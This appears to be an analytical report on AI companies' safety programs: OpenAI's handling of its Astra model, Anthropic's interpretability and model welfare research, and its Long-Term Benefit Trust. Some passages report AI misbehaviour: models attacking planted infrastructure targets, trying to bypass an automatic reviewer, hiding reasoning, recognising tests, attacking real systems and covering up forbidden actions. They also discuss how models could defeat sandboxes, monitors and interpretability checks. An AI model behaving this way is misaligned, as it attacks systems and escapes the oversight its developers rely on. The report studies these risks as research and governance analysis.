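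The decision on Astra is weaker evidence than it looks. It came only about a week after the reported break-up, so the tests and the testers were probably the ones the old team had assembled. Any damage from the reorganisation would show up later, when the tests need replacing and the experienced people have left.

The law may also have influenced OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI's compliance framework has its own top tier for cyberattacks, worded almost the same as the critical threshold, and OpenAI rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The company could therefore have delayed Astra's release just to comply. Pausing training is stronger evidence of a motive beyond compliance, because the framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has already deployed.

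But the longest pause was only partly a response to the threshold. OpenAI says the security incident led it to stop reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until August 28, while it set stricter requirements. By its own account, the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Accepting that cost and delay is evidence of leaders' beliefs about risk, but the company had just suffered a public failure and regulators were watching, so a less worried chief executive might have done the same.

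OpenAI also applied its own rule loosely. The 2025 framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards for critical models, and OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18 it was still promising the revision, and smaller-scale work on Astra had continued under the new controls. It can fairly be argued that this served the rule's purpose, because the controls were the missing standard and OpenAI stopped whatever failed to meet them. But under that reading, OpenAI writes the standard and judges its own compliance while a finished model waits for release.

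### Alignment research after Superalignment

OpenAI also continued to work on making its models behave as intended. The 2025 framework listed subjects for further study, including models that deliberately do badly on safety tests and models that sabotage their safeguards. OpenAI promised to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Its publications about Astra describe some of this research as it stood by 2026.

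After the security incident, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the hacking evaluation that the models had been taking. It planted tempting targets nearby to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for those targets in 56 percent of the tests when OpenAI turned off the safeguards it uses in its products, while Astra never did. In a second test, an automatic reviewer blocked one of the model's actions. The model could then give up, look for a safer route, retry something similar or exploit a badly configured system to get around the reviewer. OpenAI counted a retry or a bypass as a failure, and Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer.

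These results are encouraging but narrow. OpenAI wrote the tests after it knew what had gone wrong, and a model that recognised a test would also pass it. OpenAI cautioned that the 56 percent figure applies to test conditions, not normal use.

The company credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running lines of alignment research, from changes in the first stage of training to more careful grading during reinforcement learning. If so, some alignment researchers kept working on the same subject through all the reorganisations, and working inside model development helped them to change the models. But people can easily see whether a model attacked a planted target, while Superalignment worked on what to do when people can no longer tell good behaviour from bad. OpenAI also needed the Astra results to release Astra, so under the definition used here this research is largely product work, which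 the payoff explanation predicts would survive.

### Cutting side quests or moving closer to the models

OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing when it made these changes, and many observers connect the two. Engadget reports that the company called the changes a "streamlining process" and that Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI had already closed Sora, its video app. On this reading, OpenAI wanted to look focused to investors and saw a team that forecasts catastrophes as another distraction.

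The departures in those weeks only partly support that. OpenAI also replaced its chief revenue officer and lost its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, who had been on medical leave. One of Axios' sources called the exits a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The listing may well explain why OpenAI was reorganising everything at once, but it explains less about why the company split up the Preparedness team and kept its members, since that saves hardly any money.

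OpenAI is not alone in seeing a case for integration. The Next Web, in a mostly critical article, concedes that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and that many security organisations have moved their analysts next to the engineers for this reason. OpenAI's new monitoring system is an example of what integration can achieve. When automated monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, a power that the monthly report to the chief executive never gave anyone.

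Splitting the work by subject has a drawback, though, and the best argument for this is in the 2025 framework. OpenAI warned there that a model with strong hacking skills that can also act for a long time without direction could defeat the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which would leave the company unable to track any other risk. Neither the cybersecurity lead nor the self-improvement lead is responsible for a danger like that. Jain is the person in a position to notice it, and she reports to Glaese, who is responsible for research as well as safety.

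Such a manager may find it hard to win an argument against a release date. Leike told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products, as he had said in 2024. In September OpenAI wrote that developing models like Astra requires "a willingness to slow down" when safeguards fall short. The Astra delay supports this claim, although OpenAI was by then already tightening its controls after the security incident.

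Whom safety staff can reach probably matters more than where they sit in the company. Testers who work beside engineers often get problems fixed sooner, but when they disagree with research leadership, someone outside research has to hear about it. The 2023 framework promised the board a monthly report that served this purpose. OpenAI could restore the report and still keep safety staff integrated with research.

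## Anthropic's interpretability and model welfare research

Anthropic kept its interpretability research going from its first year, while OpenAI was opening and closing safety teams. Chris Olah had led interpretability at OpenAI, where most of the work stopped after he left with Dario Amodei. He started again at Anthropic in 2021, and the program was still publishing in December 2026. This is one of the more useful comparisons in the record because both companies' programs followed the same researcher's agenda.

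Anthropic also has a newer and more unusual program on model welfare, which studies whether AI systems have interests that matter morally and what a company should do if they might. This program is a harder test of the company's motives than interpretability, because customers have no obvious reason to pay for it.

### Four years of research without a use

Anthropic had nothing to sell in 2021 and did not release its chatbot, Claude, until 2023. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the founders still made interpretability "a central part of the new company's direction" and shifted the research from image recognition to language models. Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies, lists Olah, one of the founders, as the interpretability research lead.

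The team soon found some simple mechanisms in language models, such as one for copying earlier text. Then it got stuck, because most neurons responded to several unrelated words and ideas. The researchers blamed superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons.

Suppose a tiny model has only two neurons to represent cats, contracts and bridges. The first neuron could switch on for cats, the second for contracts and both for bridges. A contract about a cat would then look the same as a bridge, but such contracts are rare, so the arrangement causes few errors. But a researcher who looks at the first neuron alone finds that it responds to both cats and bridges and can't make sense of it.

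The solution was the sparse autoencoder, a technique from signal processing that other groups were trying at the same time. Researchers train a second, simpler network to learn a long list of patterns, and it must rebuild the model's activity at any moment from only a few of them. For the tiny model, the list would have three entries, one for each concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million such patterns, which it calls features, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. One stood for music genres that express discontent. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would make the list far from complete. In its information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding*, Anthropic claimed only that it could work out what a model was thinking "to some limited degree".

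Researchers could also turn a feature up or down. In 2024 they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and let the public talk to a version of Claude that kept bringing up the bridge. By 2025 they could follow a chain of features, called a circuit, through a single answer. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin.

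It is hard to say how many people did this work. The team's main methods paper of May 2026 had twenty authors, but they included Evan Hubinger, who leads a different group, alignment science. Published output is a better guide for the early years, when Anthropic published more of this research than OpenAI and DeepMind combined.

### When the work became useful

In April 2025 Amodei conceded that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". The closest he could report to a practical use was an exercise in which one group of researchers planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other groups tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

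Within months the team was working on models that Anthropic planned to release. Neel Nanda, who leads the equivalent team at Google DeepMind, opened a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, more than four years after the company's founding, so the program had an operational use by then at the latest.

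The next tool was easier to use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Claude model together. The first copy receives the numbers that make up the model's internal state at some moment and describes that state in ordinary language. The second copy tries to reproduce the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so a description that omits something important will usually score worse.

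This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two copies could in principle settle on a private code, or on a false story that happens to help the second copy, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by other methods. They also used the tool in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but gave no sign of this in its answers.

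According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), by December 2026 Anthropic was running monitors on models in use, based on tools that translate internal activity into text. Jack Lindsey, a researcher on the team, cautioned that they are not reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Amodei promised in 2025 that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially and gain a "unique advantage" in industries that need explanations for decisions, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires them. The uses on record since then are audits, investigations and monitoring. These have commercial value because they help Anthropic release its models with more confidence, but customers do not buy them.

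### What the founders have said and spent

Amodei's essay connects a general worry about catastrophe to a particular line of research, a link that Delaney and colleagues found missing. He most fears a model that learns in training to deceive people. Behavioural tests are a poor way to catch such a model, and he compares them to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Interpretability looks inside the model, so it does not depend on the model's honesty.

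Amodei also thought there was little time. He expected AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how they worked. But he did not think companies could slow down, and compared trying to do so to stopping a freight train with one's toe. Someone who holds both views would naturally fund research that might mature before such systems arrived. Yet he also wrote that truly compelling proof of danger from autonomous AI did not yet exist.

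Amodei continued his warnings in January 2026 with another essay, the 20,000-word *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings. By that autumn, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down, which he had thought nearly impossible eighteen months earlier.

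Anthropic took a different tone with investors that October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the prospectus touches on extinction only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't otherwise slow down unless its rivals do. Lawyers shape a prospectus, so it is weak evidence of what the founders privately think and better evidence of what they expect shareholders to tolerate.

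The sacrifices Anthropic made for interpretability are a better guide to its leaders' beliefs, and the biggest came early. When the company had investors' money but no income, one of its seven founders worked on interpretability, which had no customers. Anthropic had only a few dozen people, so he was a significant share of its senior talent. Amodei adds that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups, which strengthens researchers it does not control.

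The program's cost has since become small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A hypothetical team of 60 people who cost $2 million a year each, and who used the same value again in chips, would cost $240 million a year, or about a third of one percent of annualized revenue. Continuing to fund the program in 2026 is therefore much weaker evidence of the founders' beliefs than starting it in 2021 was.

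Mowshowitz has a mixed opinion of the company's wider record. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits it with doing things he values, sometimes "at substantial cost", and considers its safety culture fairly strong but still inadequate.

### The change of priorities in December 2026

Lindsey wrote on December 3, 2026, that for most of its history the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking a model into parts that people could interpret and then describing how the parts work together. Over the past year, the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

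Lindsey gives several reasons. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Developers usually supervise a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, but these may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When that happens, someone has to work out what the model was "thinking", and the interpretability team is well placed to do it.

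The statement came two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, but pressure from investors doesn't fit the dates well. Lindsey describes a shift over the whole year, and the team had published its tool for translating activity into text in May. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced much the same change by the interpretability team at DeepMind, whose parent company had been listed for two decades. Since the two teams had different owners, the likeliest cause is something they shared, such as the difficulty of the original goal or the speed at which models were improving.

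Judging by its staff, the program fairly clearly survived and was not replaced by another. The same team continues, with no reported break-up or wave of resignations, and researchers like Lindsey have worked on it through both phases. The team's compute is not public. Amodei noted that much of interpretability does not need huge computing resources, but the newer methods probably need more, since translating the internal states of a large model means training two more copies of it. If Anthropic funds that for its biggest models, the team's compute has likely grown.

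The interpretability team's mandate has changed less than the announcement suggests, because Anthropic had been pursuing two goals under that name. Olah's, by Amodei's description, was to understand everything that models do. Amodei wanted something like a medical scan, which would find lying, power-seeking and other faults without necessarily explaining the whole model. In 2025 he set a target that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Lindsey's statement demotes Olah's goal and keeps Amodei's, but the team is behind schedule if its monitors are still too unreliable to be the main defence.

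The team has also continued basic research, and still lists the science of how models think and generalise among its directions. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) described a better way to read out the concepts that a model holds in its middle layers before it answers. They did the work through the Anthropic Fellows Program, which brings in outside researchers. Anthropic lists other recent results on a kind of mental workspace in Claude, which holds thoughts that don't appear in its output, and on what lies behind a model's apparent emotions. These are scientific questions, though some of the answers also help with monitoring.

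The interpretability team's authority has probably grown. In its early years it had no part in model releases, but its findings now feed into pre-release audits. There is no public case of Anthropic holding back a model because of something the team found.

The new work carries a risk that Amodei foresaw. He wanted interpretability to be an independent check, like an exam that a student hasn't seen. If developers train a model until an internal warning sign disappears, the model may learn to hide the sign and keep the behaviour. He therefore advised against training on interpretability results, and against consulting them too often during one training run, since each fix reveals a little of the exam. A team that traces the causes of bad behaviour so that others can correct it will face this problem constantly, unlike a team that only wanted to understand models.

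On balance the program survived. It kept its people and most likely gained influence, and its members explained the change under their own names, whereas OpenAI told Superalignment's researchers that their team was being disbanded. But a growing part of the program's work now helps Anthropic release and run its models. This report treats that part as becoming product work, as training from human feedback did earlier, so each year its survival will be weaker evidence of how much the company is willing to spend on safety for its own sake.

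### Model welfare

Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* (2025) announced the second program on April 24, the same month as Amodei's essay. The company called itself "deeply uncertain" whether any AI system could have experiences that deserve moral consideration. It planned to study how to tell, what to make of models' preferences and signs of distress, and which "practical, low-cost interventions" might be worth making in the meantime. It had also supported an early project behind a report in which outside experts, including the philosopher David Chalmers, argued that conscious AI was a near-term possibility.

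Kyle Fish leads Anthropic's model welfare research. He joined the company in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches AI welfare research program* (2025), after helping to start Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the same questions. Most accounts name no other staff member, and the size of his team isn't public.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can end a conversation in extreme cases, such as repeated requests for sexual material involving children or for help with mass violence, according to *Anthropic's Model Welfare Program*, a short outside summary. Tests before release had found a strong preference against such requests and "patterns of apparent distress". Eleos has interviewed Claude about its preferences and wellbeing. Anthropic's published report on Claude Mythos Preview includes a welfare assessment that another outside summary, *Model Welfare*, describes as the most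 comprehensive to date.

Sceptics doubt that the interviews can reveal anything, because Anthropic's training shapes what Claude says about itself. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them to a pastry chef "asking the croissant he baked if it's flaky". Robert Long, who runs Eleos, agrees that the answers deserve little weight for now. He thinks it is still worth asking, partly because the answers may come to mean more as models improve and partly to set a precedent. Amodei raised the same problem in a footnote to his essay, where he wrote that developers might accidentally train models to pretend to be fine. He proposed using interpretability to look for distress without relying on what the model says.

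*A warning about 'model welfare'* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) objects to the whole idea. It calls AI systems "sequence completion engines, internally hollow" and warns that believing they are conscious would upset the political and ethical order. It also demands that companies stop training models to act as if they had feelings. This demand has some force even for people who are unsure about consciousness, because a company that trains a model to express feelings and then studies those expressions is partly studying the results of its own training.

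Welfare and safety can also conflict, though Fish disputes that they are fundamentally in tension. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five companies' models treat other AI systems in seven simulated settings. Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most consideration. It was the most likely to comfort a subordinate AI that expressed distress and, when designing experiments on other models, to add protections such as a way for them to leave. Cassel and colleagues point out that the same consideration could lead AI systems to cooperate with a misbehaving one. They measured only the models' behavior, so they can't tell whether concern for other models caused it.

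The program offers the business few of the benefits that Delaney and colleagues use to rate research. No regulator requires it, it doesn't obviously make Claude more useful, and it attracts both ridicule and admiration. The best business argument for it is that a distressed model may misbehave, which *Model Welfare* gives as Anthropic's second reason for the work, after the moral one. For that reason, the program could eventually become a branch of alignment research. The Cassel study, which Anthropic published on its alignment blog, already fits that description.

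By December 2026, the model welfare program had lasted nineteen months, nearly twice as long as Superalignment, and had changed how a commercial product behaves. But Anthropic had limited itself to cheap measures from the start. A feature that ends a tiny number of abusive conversations loses almost no revenue. The program is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders take the strange question of model welfare seriously, but it reveals little about what they would give up for it.

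### Why the two programs lasted

Anthropic's interpretability research had no practical use in its first four years, so its later usefulness can't explain why it lasted that long. Anthropic may have continued it in the hope that it would become useful. Amodei expected a commercial advantage, and some outsiders have long suspected that Anthropic also valued basic research for what it might teach about building stronger models. But OpenAI could have had the same hope, and it let its interpretability work lapse for more than two years. The practical benefits explain the program's direction in 2026 better than its survival until then.

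The contrast with OpenAI fits well with the idea that a founder can protect a research program. Olah was an employee at OpenAI, but at Anthropic he is one of seven founders who jointly hold a majority of the shareholder vote, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Any manager would find it awkward to close his program, but nobody is known to have tried, so this protection is plausible but untested. If he leaves, it will be easier to tell whether the program depended on him.

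Model welfare is a useful test of whether only founders' own projects are safe at Anthropic, because Fish is not a founder. If they were, his program would be the obvious one to cut. Amodei may be his sponsor, having written in 2025 that he suspected the subject would become important. When a chief executive protects a program because he believes in it, both belief and power can explain its survival, so these two programs don't show which explanation is right. Belief seems the better explanation for why the programs began, since the founders chose interpretability before there was any internal fight to win.

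Anthropic may have kept these programs simply because it has never had to choose between them and its commercial work. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has not had to cut them to save money. A chip shortage might have forced a choice, because researchers and customers draw on the same scarce supply. But interpretability needed few chips for most of its history, and welfare research probably still needs few. OpenAI's Superalignment team asked for a fifth of the company's compute, and Anthropic has not publicly promised any safety team a comparable share.

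This considerably weakens the comparison with OpenAI. Anthropic has shown that it will fund unprofitable research when the cost is small, and it did so when it had little money. If the pressure comes, the team's monitors are probably safe, because Anthropic needs them to run its own models. The basic science and Fish's program are more likely to be cut, and what happens to them will be better evidence of what the founders believe.

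## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors but gains nothing from the company's profits, so its trustees are well placed to object if Anthropic severely underfunds its safety research. Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back. The lawyers designed the trust before that episode, but Anthropic could draw on it when it rewrote its share structure in 2026.

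### How the trust works

In an ordinary corporation, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic argued that this pushes directors towards investors' interests, which is a problem when a product could seriously harm people who have no contract with the company. A public benefit corporation allows directors to consider those people but doesn't make directors accountable to them. Anthropic created the trust so that people who gain nothing from a higher share price would choose some of the directors.

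Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows, so it has a goal instead of a beneficiary. Most trusts hold property for somebody, such as a child, who can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. The Trust's goal matches the public benefit named in Anthropic's charter, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to Willison (2026), the 2021 charter referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

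Because the trust has no beneficiary, somebody else has to hold the trustees to its goal. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped draft the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can do this, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Investors therefore have a remedy if the trustees go too far, but the public has none if they do too little.

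The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove some directors. The number was to rise in steps, from one director out of five to two and then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It moved gradually because it thought a young company works better with fewer people to consult, and because it wanted to be able to correct an untested design. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

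Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher. The trustees elect their successors to one-year terms, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The trustees can request any information they reasonably need. The company can refuse if the information is confidential to a customer or if the effort of providing it would clearly outweigh the benefit.

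Trustees also get advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples from the company's charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Trustees who opposed such a move would need their directors to vote it down, because the right to notice does not include a veto.

If a chief executive wanted to close the interpretability team and give its chips to customers, the trustees would have no vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could ask questions, press the directors they had elected and replace them if they did nothing, though few trustees would replace directors over one team's budget.

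In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the trust to stay out of ordinary decisions and focus on extreme events. Its example was making sure that leaders have a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. Such a trust could therefore matter a great deal in a crisis without helping a research program in a normal year.

### The shareholders' failsafe

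Anthropic called the trust an experiment and kept a way to undo it. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could also act without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic calls a "failsafe". The required majority grows as the trust gains power, and reports have put it at 85 percent.

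Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, argued that this could leave the trust powerless. If shareholders can overrule, change or abolish it, the trustees can act only in ways shareholders don't much mind. He also objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders opposed.

One reply is that 85 percent is a very high bar. Shareholders with just over 15 percent of the votes could save the trust, so those who wanted to abolish it would need to organise nearly everyone else, which would probably take time and attract attention. Meanwhile, the trustees could still replace directors. Morley and colleagues defend the failsafe by arguing that nobody had tried such an arrangement before, so investors needed some protection if it went wrong.

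The charter also protects the trust better than Stein-Perlman feared. In the charter, loops found no provision that lets other shareholders override the trustees. Class T stock can be converted into ordinary shares, but only if the trust agrees.

The failsafe must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October 2026. A voting agreement that the trust seems to have signed was also private, and loops suggests that it might restrict whom the trustees can elect. Stein-Perlman's complaint about secrecy was fair. His demand for proof is harder to meet, because only an open conflict between the trustees and the shareholders could provide that proof, and no such conflict is on record.

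### What the stock market listing changed

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give its founders extra votes for the first time, to insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The listed company has five classes of stock, which Anthropic describes in the prospectus:

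| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One per share, never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
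| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F is a single share, and selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute it. Its vote decides shareholder proposals and elects every director the trust doesn't. Anthropic warns that public investors "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", as quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

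The founders' votes far exceed their stake. Dario Amodei owned about 2 percent of the company before the listing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Lichtenberg reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares and that 847 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, and the Class F share lets them keep control after they do.

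Investors also gave up the right to elect their own director. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected one, the investor Yasmin Razavi. After the listing, the founders' share controls all three seats that the trust doesn't fill.

The power to end the trust also appears to have moved. Under the 2023 design, a supermajority of shareholders could end it, which would have required the support of many outside investors. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. This protects the trust from Wall Street, but it also lets the founders, whom the trustees are supposed to oversee, remove that oversight with only their employees' support.

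The employees' part in this is the most interesting change when compared with OpenAI, where almost the whole staff threatened to quit in November 2023 and the directors gave in. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the founders could not remove those directors by ordinary vote, but the founders and employees could overrule the trust together. This in effect gives employees who sided with him a formal way to win without resigning. Employees who distrusted a founder's decision could also refuse to support it, and then the trust would stand. The vote makes the trust about as strong as its reputation among Anthropic's own staff, which was also true, informally, of OpenAI's board.

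Other rules cover what happens after the founders leave. Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. If Class T ever passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

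For now, though, the founders are involved in choosing every director. Because of the trust's power over the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", a status that exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

### The Ben & Jerry's risk

Stein-Perlman worried that the trust was too weak, but Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, the Harvard critics of mission guardians, worry about guardians who are too strong. Their main precedent is Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever left the company's social mission to an independent board whose members chose their own successors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territories. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, and the board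 sued Unilever.

A guardian has no money at stake and little reason to fear dismissal, so investors may lose a fortune from a mistake that barely affects the guardian. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the shares or insist on a way out. By this reasoning, Anthropic had to accept its failsafe to raise money. Fried and Reiter add that the mission suffers too, and Fried cites OpenAI as an example, according to Fortune (2026).

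Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI are only two cases, and quite different ones. Ben & Jerry's board fought over politics, while OpenAI's directors fired a chief executive they didn't trust and explained their decision badly. If better preparation could have saved OpenAI's directors, they needed to use their power better, and their failure doesn't show that they shouldn't have had it.

Fried's remarks about OpenAI's current directors point to a more general weakness in the argument. He thinks the law constrains them no more than it constrained the directors of 2023, but he doubts that they will "do anything crazy" soon, because Altman selected them. So the danger that guardians will wreck a company depends heavily on who chooses them. Anthropic chose its first trustees itself, and its chief executive has a say, though not a vote, in who succeeds them. Trustees chosen this way are unlikely to wreck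 the company, but they are also less likely to stop it from doing something reckless.

Investors have so far accepted the structure. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some of them to discount the stock. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company sold its shares at $83 in November and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20. This is weak evidence against Fried and Reiter, because newly listed shares often rise at first and nobody knows what the same company would have fetched with an ordinary board. Investors may also have counted on the founders to restrain the trust.

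Shareholders' patience has hardly been tested. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking them to wait while it burns billions of dollars.

### What the trust has done

The trust's clearest acts are its appointments to Anthropic's board. By April 2026 it had appointed four directors: Jay Kreps, a software executive; Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell did not mention the trust, but loops infers from the division of seats that the trustees must have chosen him. Narasimhan's arrival on April 14 gave the trust's appointees four of the seven seats, the majority that Anthropic had promised in 2023.

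The trust's majority on the board lasted about five weeks. Kreps resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and under the charter at the time the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest himself. For more than four months, the trust had the right to a majority but did not have one. The trustees could have filled the seat, perhaps quickly, although a careful search takes time and a company about to list its shares needs directors who can pass close scrutiny.

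Christiano, the only one of the first five trustees who had researched how to make AI systems behave as intended, has left the trust and now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. As of October 2026, the trust has four members and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs it. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on security.

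The trustees are capable, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. That choice has some merit, since trustees mostly judge board candidates, and a former central banker has seen how institutions behave in a crisis. But people without a research background are less likely to notice that a technical team has lost its chips or its influence. The board's safety and risk committee, whose two members are Narasimhan and Liddell, has the same weakness.

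The trustees can also influence Anthropic through advice, which is much harder to trace. They reportedly advised on the company's decision to offer its Mythos model only to selected organisations at first. Such advice could be important, but outsiders can't tell whether it changed the decision or endorsed one that Anthropic had already made. *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, adds that the trust can request outside review of the company's risk reports. That would be a more specific safety power than any Anthropic described in 2023, but the post is a weak source.

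No public account describes the trust funding a research program, rescuing one or objecting to a cut. Anthropic began interpretability research in 2021, but an earlier version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, was not due to elect a director until 2023. The program therefore got through its least-funded years before the trust had any power over the board. Anthropic announced its model welfare research in April 2025, a year before the trust's directors became a majority of the board.

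### The change to the scaling policy

The best test of the trust so far concerned a written promise. In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required safeguards for training more powerful models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. For instance, if a model could help someone build a weapon and Anthropic could not yet protect it from theft, the company would have to stop before training a stronger one.

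Some employees took the promise very seriously. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the policy, recounts that staff told a longtime critic more than a dozen times that it "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses was bound so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and reportedly dropped the pledge to pause.

The pledge gave safety programs authority. Under the old policy, a team's test results could oblige the company to stop training. Without the pledge, leaders weigh the same results against other considerations. A safety team can therefore lose its most important power while keeping its staff, chips and published mission.

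The founders' beliefs explain the revision fairly well. Amodei had written in 2025 that people could steer the progress of AI but not stop it. By late 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down, not just Anthropic. Anyone who believes that pausing alone would only give the lead to less careful rivals has an honest reason to drop the pledge. But that reason already applied in 2023, when Anthropic had much less to lose by stopping, so growing commercial stakes may have played a part.

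The trust exists to make sure that leaders don't put speed ahead of catastrophic risk, but it did not stop Anthropic from removing its plainest commitment on that subject. There is no public sign that the trustees resisted. They may have agreed with Amodei's reasoning, or objected in private and lost. They also had at most three directors on a board of seven, since Narasimhan did not join until April, so they could not have outvoted everyone else.

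### Why belief and governance are hard to tell apart

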